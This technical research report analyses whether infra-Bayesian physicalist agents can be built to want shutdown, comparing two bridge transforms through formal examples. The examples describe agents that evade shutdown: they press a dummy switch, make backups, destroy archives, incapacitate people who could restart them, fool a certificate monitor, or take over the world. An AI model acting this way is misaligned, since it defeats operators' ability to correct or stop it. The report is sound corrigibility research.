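One benefit in Ogren's case for IBP as a whole seems to require the revision. A capable AI might simulate people in enough detail that the simulations suffer, a danger that alignment researchers call mindcrime. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that a physicalist agent handles this by default, because it cares which computations run, including those in its own thoughts. To learn about a computation that would be bad to run, it can use heuristics to narrow down the possible outputs without making the exact output manifest.

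An agent with the original transform would not object to the simulation itself. It would avoid running it only if it had a better use for the computing power. An agent can object to mindcrime, or want its own computation to stop, only if the principle is given up. People who have no interest in whether an agent can want to stop may still care whether it can object to mindcrime.

The two abilities also interact. Suppose an agent dislikes running on any later history and tries to decide whether to stop by simulating exactly what it would do if it continued. The simulation makes the agent's output on a later history manifest. Its earlier steps are already manifest, so that later history counts as one it has experienced, and the agent has incurred the loss it was trying to avoid. Such an agent would have to reason about its possible future in outline.

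Ogren acknowledges that a fear of mindcrime might interfere with learning, and suggests that an agent might need not to care about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Kosoy's notes on how a physicalist agent could learn contain a similar exemption. Her proposed agent trains by running computational experiments on a simulator, and her criterion ignores what those experiments add directly to the loss. The same exemption would let an agent that wants to stop simulate its own future during training, but its dislike of running would then not extend to every place where its program runs.

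### How far the 2025 proposal goes

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the ban on preferring that a computation not run, but it does not propose a loss function for an agent that seeks shutdown. The loss in the switch example is too crude for this, because an agent whose loss is always higher when it runs would press the switch before doing any work.

A designer would probably want an agent that works until someone tells it to stop. An IBP loss can't refer directly to the physical event of giving an instruction, but it can refer to histories of the agent's program in which the instruction appears. Suppose, to use our own example, that the agent has a loss of 1 if its program takes any further step after reading "stop", and 0.5 if it leaves its task unfinished. If the instruction arrives halfway through the task, stopping has a loss of 0.5 and finishing has a loss of 1, so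 the agent prefers to stop. But it could have finished with a loss of 0 if it had kept the instruction from arriving, so it would accept up to 0.5 of extra loss to avoid reading it. If the penalty for unfinished work no longer applied once the instruction arrived, the agent could stop with a loss of 0 and would gain nothing by avoiding the instruction. The new transform allows either loss function and gives no guidance on which to use.

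The theory around the new transform is also incomplete. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap left in IBP once monotonicity is removed. Several proofs in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* use the monotonicity principle, so nobody yet knows how much of that paper's treatment of quantum physics carries over to the new transform. Kosoy's notes on learning take a similar approach to the new one, placing conditions on beliefs that closely resemble Definition 3 and using a loss that depends on α but need not be monotone. She has also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it comes with beliefs about mathematics. Ogren does not appear to have published a sequel.

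The second transform weakens the claim that physicalism itself requires the monotonicity principle. Both transforms use the same physical hypotheses and the same test for which programs can be idle, but only one of them leads to the principle. This doesn't establish which transform is correct. Ogren suggests looking for a list of axioms that only one bridge transform satisfies, which might support the conservative version or lead to a better one. The result would depend heavily on the choice of axioms. For example, the original transform guarantees that narrowing a belief never adds possibilities to the result. Ogren gives a counterexample to this for the conservative transform, so taking that guarantee as an axiom would rule out the conservative transform from the start.

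## Can an agent under the principle want to stop?

Anyone who keeps the original bridge transform for its guarantees also has to keep the monotonicity principle. An agent built this way can still press its own off switch, and will sometimes accept a large loss to do so. But it can't prefer that the switch work when nothing else depends on whether it works. The results in this section are derived here from Kosoy and Appel's 2021 definitions, except where a source is credited.

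### Issuing a stop command

The principle compares two universes only if every program has the same output in both. This includes the agent's own program, whose output differs between a universe where the agent issues the command "stop" and one where it issues "continue". The principle therefore doesn't rank these two universes, and a designer can assign any losses to the two commands.

Suppose every complete life that begins with "stop" has a loss of 0 and every other life has a loss of 1. Definition 3.1 turns this loss on lives into a loss on universes by evaluating an unfinished life by its worst completion. Every completion has a loss of 0 if the agent's first action is "stop", however soon its life then ends, and a loss of 1 if the first action is "continue". This loss obeys the principle, and the agent would accept up to 1 in extra loss to choose "stop".

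If the command is connected to a switch that works with probability r, the loss after "stop" is 0 whether or not the switch works. The agent's score is therefore 0 for every r, so it gains nothing from a more reliable switch.

That may be good enough for an operator who maintains the switch, because the agent issues the command and doesn't interfere with what follows. It is no longer good enough if the agent also gains something from running. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to the loss if the agent's next step doesn't run, and the agent has two controls that both count as issuing "stop". One cuts the power with probability 0.9, and the other is a dummy that isn't connected to anything. The loss is then 0.18 for the working control, 0 for the dummy, and still 1 for "continue", so the agent always uses the dummy to issue "stop".

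A designer might instead try to reward the experience of having stopped. Kosoy told Filan that a selfish agent wants the universe to run its source code on particular inputs, such as those it would receive while taking a nice bath and eating tasty food. In this case, the input would be a message that the shutdown succeeded. But the agent's program has to run to receive any input, so this agent wants at least one more step after the shutdown. The message also doesn't need to be true, because an IBP agent values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself and can therefore simulate itself reading the message. The universe has already run all the earlier steps, so the simulated history counts as one the agent has experienced.

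### Two buttons

An agent that presses a working off switch may prefer that button to any other, regardless of what the button does. We can test for this by swapping the buttons' wires.

Suppose the agent has two buttons, a and b. Under hypothesis A, pressing a ends the agent and pressing b leaves it running. Under hypothesis B, these effects are swapped. The hypotheses differ in nothing else the agent cares about. Let L(a, off) be the loss when the agent presses a and none of its later steps run, and L(a, on) the loss when it presses a and they do run. L(b, off) and L(b, on) are defined the same way for b.

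An agent that wants to stop should prefer the button that ends it under either hypothesis:

$$L(a,\text{off})<L(b,\text{on}),\qquad L(b,\text{off})<L(a,\text{on}).$$

The monotonicity principle requires that, for the same button, running on is never worse than stopping:

$$L(a,\text{on})\le L(a,\text{off}),\qquad L(b,\text{on})\le L(b,\text{off}).$$

Putting the four inequalities together gives

$$L(a,\text{off})<L(b,\text{on})\le L(b,\text{off})<L(a,\text{on})\le L(a,\text{off}),$$

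so L(a, off) would have to be smaller than itself. No loss function that obeys the principle can express the wish to stop in this sense.

The inequalities also limit how strong a partial preference can be. Let m_A be the extra loss the agent would accept under A to press the button that ends it, and let m_B be the same quantity under B. A negative value means that the agent prefers the other button. Then

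$$m_A+m_B=\big[L(a,\text{on})-L(a,\text{off})\big]+\big[L(b,\text{on})-L(b,\text{off})\big]\le 0.$$

An agent that would accept 0.3 to stop under A must therefore accept at least 0.3 to keep running under B. For example, its loss might be 0 when it presses a and 0.3 when it presses b. An experimenter who tested it only under A would see it shut itself down every time, but after the rewiring it would press the same button and keep running.

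A designer could ignore the principle and assign a loss of 0 to "off" and 1 to "on". By Proposition 3.1, the agent would then act on the monotone version of that loss, f_max, and the proof applies to f_max.

We can also derive the contradiction directly, for every loss function and without the small correction to f_max for policies. When pressing a ends the agent, the original transform still admits every case that it admits when pressing a leaves the agent running. The worst case for a is therefore at least as bad under A as under B. In the same way, the worst case for b is at least as bad under B as under A. These two facts can replace the two monotonicity inequalities in the chain, and the contradiction follows as before. If the agent would act again after the press, we can read each L as the score of the best policy that begins with that button, and nothing else changes. Kosoy made the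 same point less formally to Filan, saying that whatever the agent does, it has to plan for the unwanted program running anyway.

The direct argument depends on those extra cases. The conservative transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* can rule them out, and the proof then fails.

The proof also holds if the buttons stop some other program, so a second IBP agent given the switch cannot want the first to stop as an end in itself either. Kosoy has made a related point about debate, a safety proposal in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and one wins exactly what the other loses. If a loss function and its negative both obey the principle, neither can depend on which programs are running. She expects two IBP debaters to cooperate in taking over the world and then run each debater's source code on the input "I won the debate".

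### When the agent can see which button works

In the proof, the agent sees the same things under A and B before it presses a button. Suppose instead that a light is red under A and green under B. The program's responses to red and to green are separate outputs, so the designer can give them separate losses. Let the loss be 0 if the agent presses a after red or b after green, and 1 otherwise. This loss obeys the principle because it doesn't depend on what runs afterwards. The agent strictly prefers the working button under both wirings, and it passes the test of swapping the wires as long as the light changes with them.

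But this preference depends on the light, not on stopping. If we keep the light red and swap only the wires, the two-button proof applies again. An agent that mistakenly sees red under B presses a, keeps running, and has a loss of 0. With a light that is right 95% of the time, the agent stops 95% of the time and gains nothing from repairing the light. If we again add 0.2 to the loss when the next step doesn't run, this light gives a loss of 0.19. Reversing its colours makes it right only 5% of the time and lowers the loss to 0.01, so the agent would accept up to 0.18 in extra loss to have them reversed.

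More evidence doesn't change this. A second light or a printed wiring diagram adds to the agent's history, and the proof applies to every possible set of readings. If a designer can keep the signal accurate and out of the agent's reach, the agent will stop, but it won't help keep the signal accurate.

If the agent is still running after it presses a button, it also learns that the press failed. Suppose the loss is 0 if its program outputs "press a" first and "press b" on finding itself still running, and 1 otherwise. This loss depends only on program outputs, so it obeys the principle. The first press stops the agent under A, and the second stops it under B. Under A the second press never happens, but the agent is still responsible for one action beyond the last one the universe ran, so its policy has a loss of 0 under A too. The agent therefore stops under both wirings without any light.

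The agent would also score 0 if both buttons were dead, so it carries out a sequence of presses and is indifferent to the result. The method also fails with a third button if button a is the one that works. The agent isn't responsible for what it would do after a second press that never happens, so the worst case includes a program that gets the third press wrong, and every policy scores 1. The naive definition of consistency with a policy, under which the agent is responsible for all of its program's outputs, would avoid this problem but bring back the problems with learning.

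### Stopping to make room for something else

The agent can strictly prefer an outcome in which it stops if stopping lets some other computation run. Let A now stand for the agent's next step and U for a computation that the user values, and suppose only one machine is available. The principle requires "neither" to be the worst case and "both" the best, as with the red and green rooms, but it doesn't rank "A only" against "U only".

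| What the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| neither | 10 |
| A only | 8 |
| U only | 3 |
| both | 2 |

An agent with these losses gives up the machine, and it would accept up to 5 in extra loss to do so. The two-button proof doesn't apply, because the off button now also starts U. The universe in which the agent stops has a manifest fact that the other universe lacks, so neither universe's α contains the other's.

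U could be very large. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with pro-social values can care about programs that represent other people, or about a single program that represents a whole society, including the interactions between its members. If the agent's use of a power station or a data centre were hindering such a computation, it could prefer to stop for the sake of the people in it.

But running both is at least as good as running U alone. With the losses in the table, the agent would accept up to 1 in added loss to get a second machine so that it could keep running beside U. The designer can remove this incentive by giving "both" a loss of 3. The agent then has no reason to get a second machine, but if someone else provides one, it has no reason to stop either, because it had a reason to stop only while there wasn't enough hardware to run both.

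### A certificate that runs only after shutdown

A designer could try to create the shortage on purpose. Suppose K is a program with no other use, and a monitor runs it only after checking that the agent's machine is off. The agent's loss is 0 if K runs and 10 if it doesn't. If shutting down is the only way to get K to run, the agent will accept almost any other loss below 10 to shut down.

The loss depends on whether K runs, though, not on who runs it. If the agent has the code for K, it can run K itself and continue, which also has a loss of 0. It then prefers to continue if it gets any value from doing so.

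The obvious repair breaks the principle. It gives a loss of 0 when K runs and the agent doesn't, and a loss of 10 in the other three cases. Under f_max, "K only" also gets a loss of 10, because the case in which both run includes everything in "K only" and has a loss of 10. All four cases then have the same loss, so the agent no longer cares about the certificate.

No program is logically incompatible with the agent's next step either, because for every y there is a case α = {y} in which all programs run. Only physical limits can keep two programs from both running, and the agent may be able to ease those limits.

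Secrecy is more promising. Suppose K needs a long random input that only the monitor holds, and the loss function identifies that input by a fingerprint from which the agent can't work it out. Then the agent can't simply run K itself, but it could still steal the input, or move to another machine and leave the first one switched off for the monitor to inspect. Let c be the least value the agent must give up to carry out such a trick, and let v be the value it gets from continuing. The agent shuts down honestly if c is greater than v and cheats if c is less than v.

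This could work well for an agent that gains little from running and can't easily fool the monitor. But the certificate makes shutdown an ordinary security problem, and c is likely to fall as the agent becomes more capable.

### Backups

Under IBP, the number of identical copies doesn't matter, so an agent can lose a copy without being worse off by its own standards. If a second computer is running the agent's program on the same history, shutting down the first leaves α unchanged. The agent therefore has no reason to resist shutdown of its own machine while such a backup is running, but it does have a reason to make a backup if it lacks one.

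Without a backup, the agent that loses 1 if its next step doesn't run has a score of 0.9 with the switch that works nine times out of ten. If it makes a backup that runs the step with probability 0.95, independently of the switch, the step fails to run only if the switch works and the backup fails. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. By Proposition 2.6, the score falls to 0.045, so the backup is worth 0.855. A second backup of the same quality would lower the score to 0.00225, so it is worth only about 0.043.

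Disarming the switch would lower the score to 0, which is hardly better than having one backup. If the penalty for disarming is at least 0.045 larger than the penalty for copying a file, because people watch the switch more closely than the network, the agent will copy the file and leave the switch alone. It will then let the operators turn it off, as would an agent that didn't mind stopping, so the operators can't distinguish the two by testing only the switch.

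The backup counts fully even if it is only a stored copy that someone restarts ten years after the shutdown, provided it resumes from the same history.

An agent that gains from running can't assume that a large universe already contains copies of it and so decide not to make any. It plans for the worst case, which contains no other copies unless its hypotheses imply that one exists. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* applies the same reasoning to unseen ice cream.

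When copies have different histories, the best-off copy determines the loss. In the two-room example, two red rooms give a loss of 2, one of each colour gives 5, and two green rooms give 8. An agent that stops just after leaving a red room has a loss of 5. A backup that has also seen a red room can still reach 2, but one that has already seen a green room can reach 5 at best, so it would not reduce the loss.

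An agent that has just left a green room may prefer to be replaced. Suppose each room is red with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If the agent continues, its expected loss is 6.5. If a fresh copy replaces it and starts from the beginning, the expected loss is 5, because the new copy might get two red rooms. The agent would therefore accept up to 1.5 in added loss to end its present run and start again. Here too, the agent stops to make room for something else, and it would do better if both could run. If the old copy can continue beside the new one, the expected loss falls to about 4.6.

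Restarts also interfere with steep discounting of later rewards, a standard way to make an agent care less about its distant future. Kosoy has pointed out that an IBP agent has no time discount in the usual sense. A steep discount makes it care mainly about its program running on short histories, and it values such a run equally whether it happens today or a thousand years from now. The agent may care little whether its present run continues, but it has good reason to arrange new runs that begin well. Kosoy thinks it would have a strong incentive to take over the world and then run its source code on whatever inputs it wanted.

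(If the loss is a sum over different histories instead of the loss of the best-off copy, ending an instance can cost something even when a better-off one continues. An identical backup still removes the cost completely.)

### Breaking ties in favour of stopping

The agent that loses 1 if its next step runs has a score of 1 whether or not it presses the switch. A designer could therefore add a rule that the agent breaks ties between policies by choosing the one that stops.

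The rule needs a way to tell which policy that is. It can use the ultraprobability that the step is idle, which is 0.9 if the agent presses the switch that works nine times out of ten and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's worst-case reasoning can't distinguish the policies, because the ultraprobability that the step runs is 1 whatever the agent does. The designer can therefore have the agent compare scores first and break ties using this upper bound on being idle, in which case the agent presses the switch.

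However, a penalty as small as 0.01 for the effort of pressing breaks the tie. In the two-room example, an agent that has just left a red room gains 3q from continuing, where q is the probability that the next room is red. Even if q is only 0.001, the agent gains 0.003 by continuing, so the tie-break does not apply.

The designer could widen the rule so that the agent stops whenever stopping scores within 0.5 of the best available policy. The agent in the two-room example would then stop if q is at most 1/6, whether or not anyone had asked it to. If q is higher, it would keep going even after being asked to stop, although an off switch matters most when the agent still has a lot to gain by continuing.

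A better approach is to make continuing worthless once an instruction to stop arrives. Suppose that, after the first red room, the agent either receives the instruction or goes on to the second room. The designer assigns the same loss, c, to every life that contains the instruction, whatever follows it. Nothing the agent does in its own life after reading the instruction then changes its loss, so the tie-break can stop it. This loss obeys the principle, but the designer still has to choose c.

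With q = 1/2, the agent's expected loss without the instruction is 3.5. If c is 5, the agent will accept up to 1.5 in extra loss to avoid receiving the instruction. If c is 2, it will accept up to 1.5 to receive it. If c is 3.5, it has no reason to do either.

Even then, the tie may break, because the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy. After reading the instruction, the agent might be able to start another copy that has seen the red room but not the instruction. That copy has an even chance of seeing a second red room, which would lower the loss to 2. If its second room is green, the loss stays at 3.5. Starting the copy before stopping therefore lowers the agent's expected loss by 0.75, to 2.75.

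Setting c to 2 removes this incentive, since no copy can do better than 2. But the agent then wants to receive the instruction, and it can do so without waiting for the operators. It can simulate itself leaving the red room and reading the word "stop", and the simulated history counts as one it has experienced.

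## Does removing the principle make judgements about stopping unreliable?

The conservative transform lets an agent prefer to stop, but the agent's judgement that it has stopped is only as reliable as its description of physics, and a more detailed description can reverse it. Kosoy and Appel saw this problem in 2021, when they wrote that keeping only the maximal points would spoil two properties of the original transform. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

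### What the original transform guarantees

The first property, Proposition 2.9, is about learning more while the set of physical states stays the same. If a belief Θ₁ is contained in a belief Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is contained in Br(Θ₂). This follows directly from Definition 1.1. A contribution passes the test when the belief contains everything the rules turn it into, so a smaller belief makes the test stricter.

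Proposition 2.10 is about describing the same world more finely. Let t be the map that takes each detailed physical state to the rough state it belongs to, such as an arrangement of atoms to "lamp on". For any belief Θ about the detailed states,

$$(\mathrm{id}_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}_{\Gamma}\times t)_*\,\Theta\big).$$

On the left, the agent works out what is running from the detailed description and then forgets the details, while on the right it forgets the details first. Every possibility on the left is also on the right.

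A policy's score is the highest expected loss in a set, so shrinking the set can't raise it. If an agent calculates from a rough description that a plan has a loss of at most 3, a finer description of the same world won't raise that figure above 3.

As Kosoy and Appel noted, an agent with this guarantee can never be certain that a program is idle. The following argument, worked out here, shows that this holds for any bridge transform. Suppose we take a belief about program outputs and physical states, and refine it by adding to the physical state a ledger of every program's output. If we forget the ledger, we get the original belief back. But the physical state now contains every output, so any sensible transform has to count every program as running. Proposition 2.10 then requires the transform to allow the possibility that every program is running under the original belief too, so a cleverer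 version of the conservative transform would have the same limitation.

### Ignorance treated as idleness

Ogren's counterexample to Proposition 2.9 for the conservative transform has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. Suppose first that the agent is totally ignorant, so its belief contains every contribution. The original transform then allows every combination of program outputs and manifest facts. The conservative transform keeps only the cases with α = {1, 2}, so the agent is certain that physics has no connection with the program.

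Suppose the agent then learns that universe 1 is the true one. Its new belief is contained in the old one, but the conservative transform now gives α = {1}, which means that the program is certainly running. The agent was certain that the program was idle, and learning more was enough to make it certain that the program runs.

If the agent learned the output by computing it, the only mistake was starting with a physical description that left out the agent's own future calculation. But ignorance can also distort a choice about shutdown, as an example constructed for this report shows.

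Suppose an agent loses 1 if its next step runs. It can use the familiar switch, which works nine times out of ten, for an expected loss of 0.1, or it can use an unfamiliar device. If it knows that the device is either a perfect switch or a dummy, but has no probabilities for the two, the worst case is a loss of 1, so it uses the familiar switch. If it knows nothing about the device, its belief also allows the screen to show 0 when the output is 1. Any reading is then compatible with any output, so no reading is evidence that the program ran. The conservative transform therefore gives the device a loss of 0, and the agent prefers the device to the switch.

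In this example, the agent plans for the worst physics but assumes that as little is running as that physics permits. Planning for the worst therefore fails in its purpose of making the agent careful about things it doesn't understand. A realistic agent would rarely know so little about a device, but the example shows that a designer cannot make an agent cautious just by giving it a very wide belief.

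### A dark screen and a working register

Finer descriptions cause trouble even when the agent's beliefs are specific and correct. In another example constructed for this report, a switch turns off the agent's screen, but the machine keeps computing. A coarse description records only that the screen is dark, whatever the program's next output would be. A finer description includes a memory register, which holds 0 if the output is 0 and 1 if it is 1.

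| Description of physics | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | may be running or idle | certainly idle |
| Screen and register | certainly running | certainly running |

Everything in the coarse description is true, and forgetting the register turns the finer description into exactly the coarse one. Yet an agent that loses 1 for running calculates a loss of 0 from the coarse description and 1 from the finer one. Under the original transform, it calculates a loss of 1 from both.

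Adding detail to the description doesn't change the judgement if the detail doesn't depend on the program. If the finer description adds a speck of dust that drifts left or right at random, the agent still counts as stopped under the conservative transform. If the register has decayed until it matches the output only 55% of the time, the two distributions differ by 0.1 and the agent's loss is 0.1. The judgement "stopped" is therefore correct, by the theory's definition, if the description includes everything that depends on what the agent would do next.

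The errors are also all omissions, since a finer description can reveal a computation that the agent missed but can't show that one it was sure of never happened. If the conservative transform implies from a coarse description that a program is certainly running, it implies the same from every finer one. (Every case that the original transform allows lies below a maximal case and has at least as much running as that maximal case does. By Proposition 2.10, the finer description stays within the allowed cases.)

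When Kosoy proposed the conservative transform, she wrote that the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning in the new framework, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. She expected this to limit the guarantees anyone could prove.

### Whether a prior over descriptions repairs this

An IBP agent averages over its hypotheses, so it can give some weight to a description that includes the register and some to one that includes only the screen. Suppose it can stop either by blanking the screen, which adds nothing to its loss, or by cutting the power, which also clears the register but adds 0.1 to its loss. Let w be the prior probability of the description with the register.

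| How the agent calculates | Blank the screen | Cut the power |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, screen only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Conservative, screen and register | 1 | 0.1 |
| Conservative, both by prior probability | w | 0.1 |
| Original, with any of these beliefs | 1 | 1.1 |

The conservative agent cuts the power whenever w is above 0.1. The agent with the original transform never does, because it expects its program to be running somewhere either way and sees no point in the effort. Its estimates are more dependable only in the sense that it never expects to achieve anything by cutting the power. For getting the machine to stop, an agent that can misjudge is more useful than one that can't act on any judgement.

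However, the repair depends on the prior. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If these two descriptions are the only candidates, the agent cuts the power when the register takes up to three more bits to describe (w = 1/9), and blanks the screen when it takes four (w = 1/17). Looking at the screen doesn't help, since it will be dark under both descriptions. The danger comes from parts of the world the agent has never had reason to model. An agent that has read its registers in the past needs a hypothesis that explains those readings, and that hypothesis will probably also cover the register after the screen goes dark.

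A designer might prefer to combine the descriptions under Knightian uncertainty and have the agent plan for the worst of them. This works in the example, where blanking the screen then scores 1 and cutting the power scores 0.1. But if we add a description in which some unseen detail records the output whatever the agent does, the scores become 1 and 1.1, and the agent has the same preference as under the original transform. With ordinary probabilities, this sceptical description would have much less effect. Giving it probability 0.2 brings the two scores closer together but doesn't change which option is better. So the agent can take the possibility of unseen computations seriously and still want to stop, provided it can assign that possibility a probability.

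### What researchers have proved about learning

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the agent obtained. A regret bound limits how fast regret can grow. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round goes to zero, and we can say the agent has learned.

In 2025, the creators of IBP published bounds for agents that hold sets of probability distributions. In the setting that Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study, the agent chooses an action in each round, sees an observation, and receives a reward that depends on both. A model M gives a set of distributions for each action, and nature may pick any distribution from the set, even in response to what has happened so far. The regret of an algorithm π over T rounds is

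$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where f^M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a under M, and the outer maximum is over all environments θ that are consistent with M. For tasks with a finite number of states, divided into episodes of fixed length, they prove a bound that grows roughly as the square root of T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of about ten. The best earlier bound, which grew as T to the power 2/3, would fall by a factor of less than five. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

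This is a theory of Cartesian agents. The reward depends on what the agent does and sees, there is no α, and the agent is present for all T rounds. An agent that stops receives no further observations, so it cannot learn whether stopping worked.

Their definition can't be carried over unchanged to the conservative transform either. Appel and Kosoy point out that several models can be true of one environment, and an algorithm that learns well must have low regret against every true model in its class. This is reasonable in their setting because a vague but true model never guarantees a lower loss than the agent can achieve. Under the conservative transform, such a model can guarantee a loss that no algorithm can achieve. Suppose that every day the agent has to stop a fresh program on another machine, using the two methods in the table, and that the register is really there. The screen-only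 model is true of everything it describes and guarantees a loss of 0 per day, but the best the agent can do is 0.1 per day, by cutting the power. After 1,000 days, every algorithm will have a regret of at least 100 against this model, and that minimum grows in proportion to time.

Our calculation supports the most direct form of Kosoy and Appel's suspicion, that giving up refinement rules out learning if regret is measured against every true description. We could exclude the screen-only model by counting a description as true only if it omits nothing that depends on the relevant programs, but the agent has no way to check that a description meets this condition.

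Ogren thinks that monotonicity is resolved and that learning theory is the biggest remaining gap. This doesn't contradict the 2021 prediction, which was about a theory of learning that didn't exist for either transform.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between rounds. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The agent has no bridge transform, so it has no beliefs about which programs are running.

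### Kosoy's sketch of a physicalist learner

Kosoy has sketched a criterion for learning that avoids the difficulty with true descriptions because it doesn't require the agent to learn physics. She argues that learning about the physical universe is impossible in general because the universe contains traps, mistakes that an agent can't undo. Mathematics has no traps, so an agent with enough computing power can experiment on it freely.

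Her agent has three modules. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs computational experiments, including rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses the experiments, receives the results, and at the end of training writes a program for the Controller. In deployment, the Controller runs this program and interacts with the outside world. The prior about physics stays fixed, while the agent learns the mathematics it needs to plan well by that prior.

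In simplified notation, and leaving out an allowance for randomised choices, the criterion is

$$\sum_{\tau<N}\ell_\tau(\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}\ell_\tau(\pi)+e_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big).$$

Here τ is the length of training, ℓ_τ(μ) is the expected loss from the agent's actual way of learning, and the minimum is the lowest loss it could have had by switching to another policy after that training. The factor e_τ is the probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent that reached that point in training, and ε must shrink to zero as N grows.

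This suits an agent that may want to stop. The agent finishes learning before deployment, so it doesn't need feedback from its own shutdown, and a Controller that switches the machine off at once can satisfy the criterion. But the criterion measures losses by the agent's own prior about physics. If that prior gives the register too little weight, the agent will blank the screen, and longer training won't correct the error. The criterion avoids the impossible demand because it doesn't test whether the judgement "stopped" is true.

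The exemption for simulated computations is part of this sketch, and it also covers the physical side effects of the experiments. Kosoy's reason is that learning needs unlimited experimentation, which is usually incompatible with counting those effects. For an agent that cares about its own running, the exemption can make the calculated loss too low. Suppose the agent loses 1 if its program takes any step, anywhere, after reading "stop". During training, the Learner runs an exact simulation of what the agent would do after reading "stop". If the simulation counts, the loss is already 1 whatever the Controller does, so all programs for the Controller give the same loss and the agent has no reason to learn to stop. If the simulation doesn't count, the agent can learn to use the switch that works nine times out of ten and calculate a loss of 0.1. A bound would apply to that calculated loss,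 although the agent's loss by the full definition is 1.

Kosoy considers whether the ignored effects could be dangerous. She thinks it unlikely that anything inside the Simulator would learn to launch a cyberattack, since the system receives no outside observations during training. Her argument addresses safety but does not change the gap between 0.1 and 1. An operator might not care about that gap, because the simulated steps were over before anyone pressed the switch.

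### What would settle the dispute

A regret bound for agents that use the conservative transform would show that they can learn without the refinement properties. To bear on stopping, the bound would have to cover losses that rise when the agent's program runs, and specify how much of the agent's own experimentation those losses include. Kosoy has not claimed to have such a bound. Her research notes page, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, dates one of her comments on the subject to 12 December 2025. In it she says that an agent should be Bayesian about physics and a learner about logic, and that her criterion expresses this idea. She believes the criterion implies a condition close to one called "Eventual Learning", but describes a formal demonstration as future work.

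A convincing failure case would give the true description reasonable prior weight and still leave the agent with a loss that no amount of training removes. The dark screen doesn't meet this standard, because its agent gives the register no weight, and such an agent will go wrong under almost any theory. Somebody could search for small examples by computer. When all the sets are finite, the test in Definition 1.1 has one condition for each rule s, so there are 4 conditions for two computational universes and about 16.8 million for eight.

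Ogren's proposal to characterise the transform by axioms is less likely to settle the matter on its own. Some natural axioms don't distinguish the candidates. For example, applying either transform again to its own result, with the manifest facts as the physical state, leaves that result unchanged. Only the conservative transform satisfies the stronger axiom that every computationalist hypothesis is left unchanged in this way, including those on which a program is certainly idle. By the ledger argument, no transform that counts recorded outputs as running can satisfy both this axiom and Proposition 2.10. Anyone choosing axioms therefore has to decide first whether an agent may ever be certain that a program has stopped.

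## Is "my program runs nowhere" what shutdown should mean?

Suppose an agent uses the conservative transform, has a good description of physics, and loses 1 if its next step runs. It can want to stop, and it can tell when it has stopped. But it wants its program never to run on a later history anywhere in the universe. Operators who turn off a machine usually want much less than that, and sometimes want something else. The consequences under the next three headings are worked out here from the published definitions.

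### Every machine or none

An IBP agent's loss depends on program outputs and manifest facts, and neither includes a location. If we swap the labels of two servers throughout the description of physics, the bridge transform makes the same facts manifest, so the loss doesn't change. The agent therefore can't prefer that its program stop on one server in particular.

Suppose ten servers run the agent on the same history, and each has a switch that works nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Identical copies make the same choice, so if one presses its switch, they all do. All ten servers then shut down with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which gives the agent a loss of about 0.65. If one server has no switch, the loss is 1 whether the agent presses or not. An effort penalty of 0.01 is then enough to make it leave the other nine running, even if the operators badly need the electricity.

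A designer can refer to one machine indirectly, just as an IBP agent can want paperclips. The loss function would contain a model of physics and a description of the laboratory, and it would penalise any computation of that model in which the machine in the corner is on. But the description has to be detailed enough to pick out the machine, which brings back much of the complexity of bridge rules. The loss function would also penalise a simulated machine in a simulated laboratory as much as the real one.

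### Predictions and archives

After a shutdown, investigators may want to know what the agent would have done next. If they work it out exactly, its output becomes manifest, and the agent has failed to stop. Accurate estimates count in part, as the decayed memory register did. If the investigators' answer to a yes-or-no question would match the program's output 95% of the time, whichever output it was, the agent's loss is 0.9, compared with 0.2 if the answer would match 60% of the time. The agent therefore prefers a crude investigation, while its operators presumably want a careful one.

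An archived copy of the source code is not a running program, because the file is the same whatever the program would output. But suppose there is a 0.2 chance that someone eventually restarts the program from the archive. If the agent presses a switch that works nine times out of ten, its program stays idle with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its loss is 0.28. Destroying the archive first would lower the loss to 0.1, so the agent would accept up to 0.18 in extra loss to do it. With a perfect switch, it would accept up to 0.2.

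So making the switch more reliable strengthens the agent's reason to interfere with anyone who could run its program later. It has to interfere before it stops, and it cares whether the program runs at any time after that. Deleting backups would help, as would disabling a data centre or incapacitating the people who might want the program back. A large enough penalty for harming people would outweigh this incentive, but the designer would have to add it separately.

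The agent has no reason to destroy records of what it has already done. The physical state covers all of history, so erasing a log doesn't change the fact that the world once depended on the output recorded in it. Past steps of the computation remain manifest, so the agent can only prevent later ones.

### Stopping and carrying on anyway

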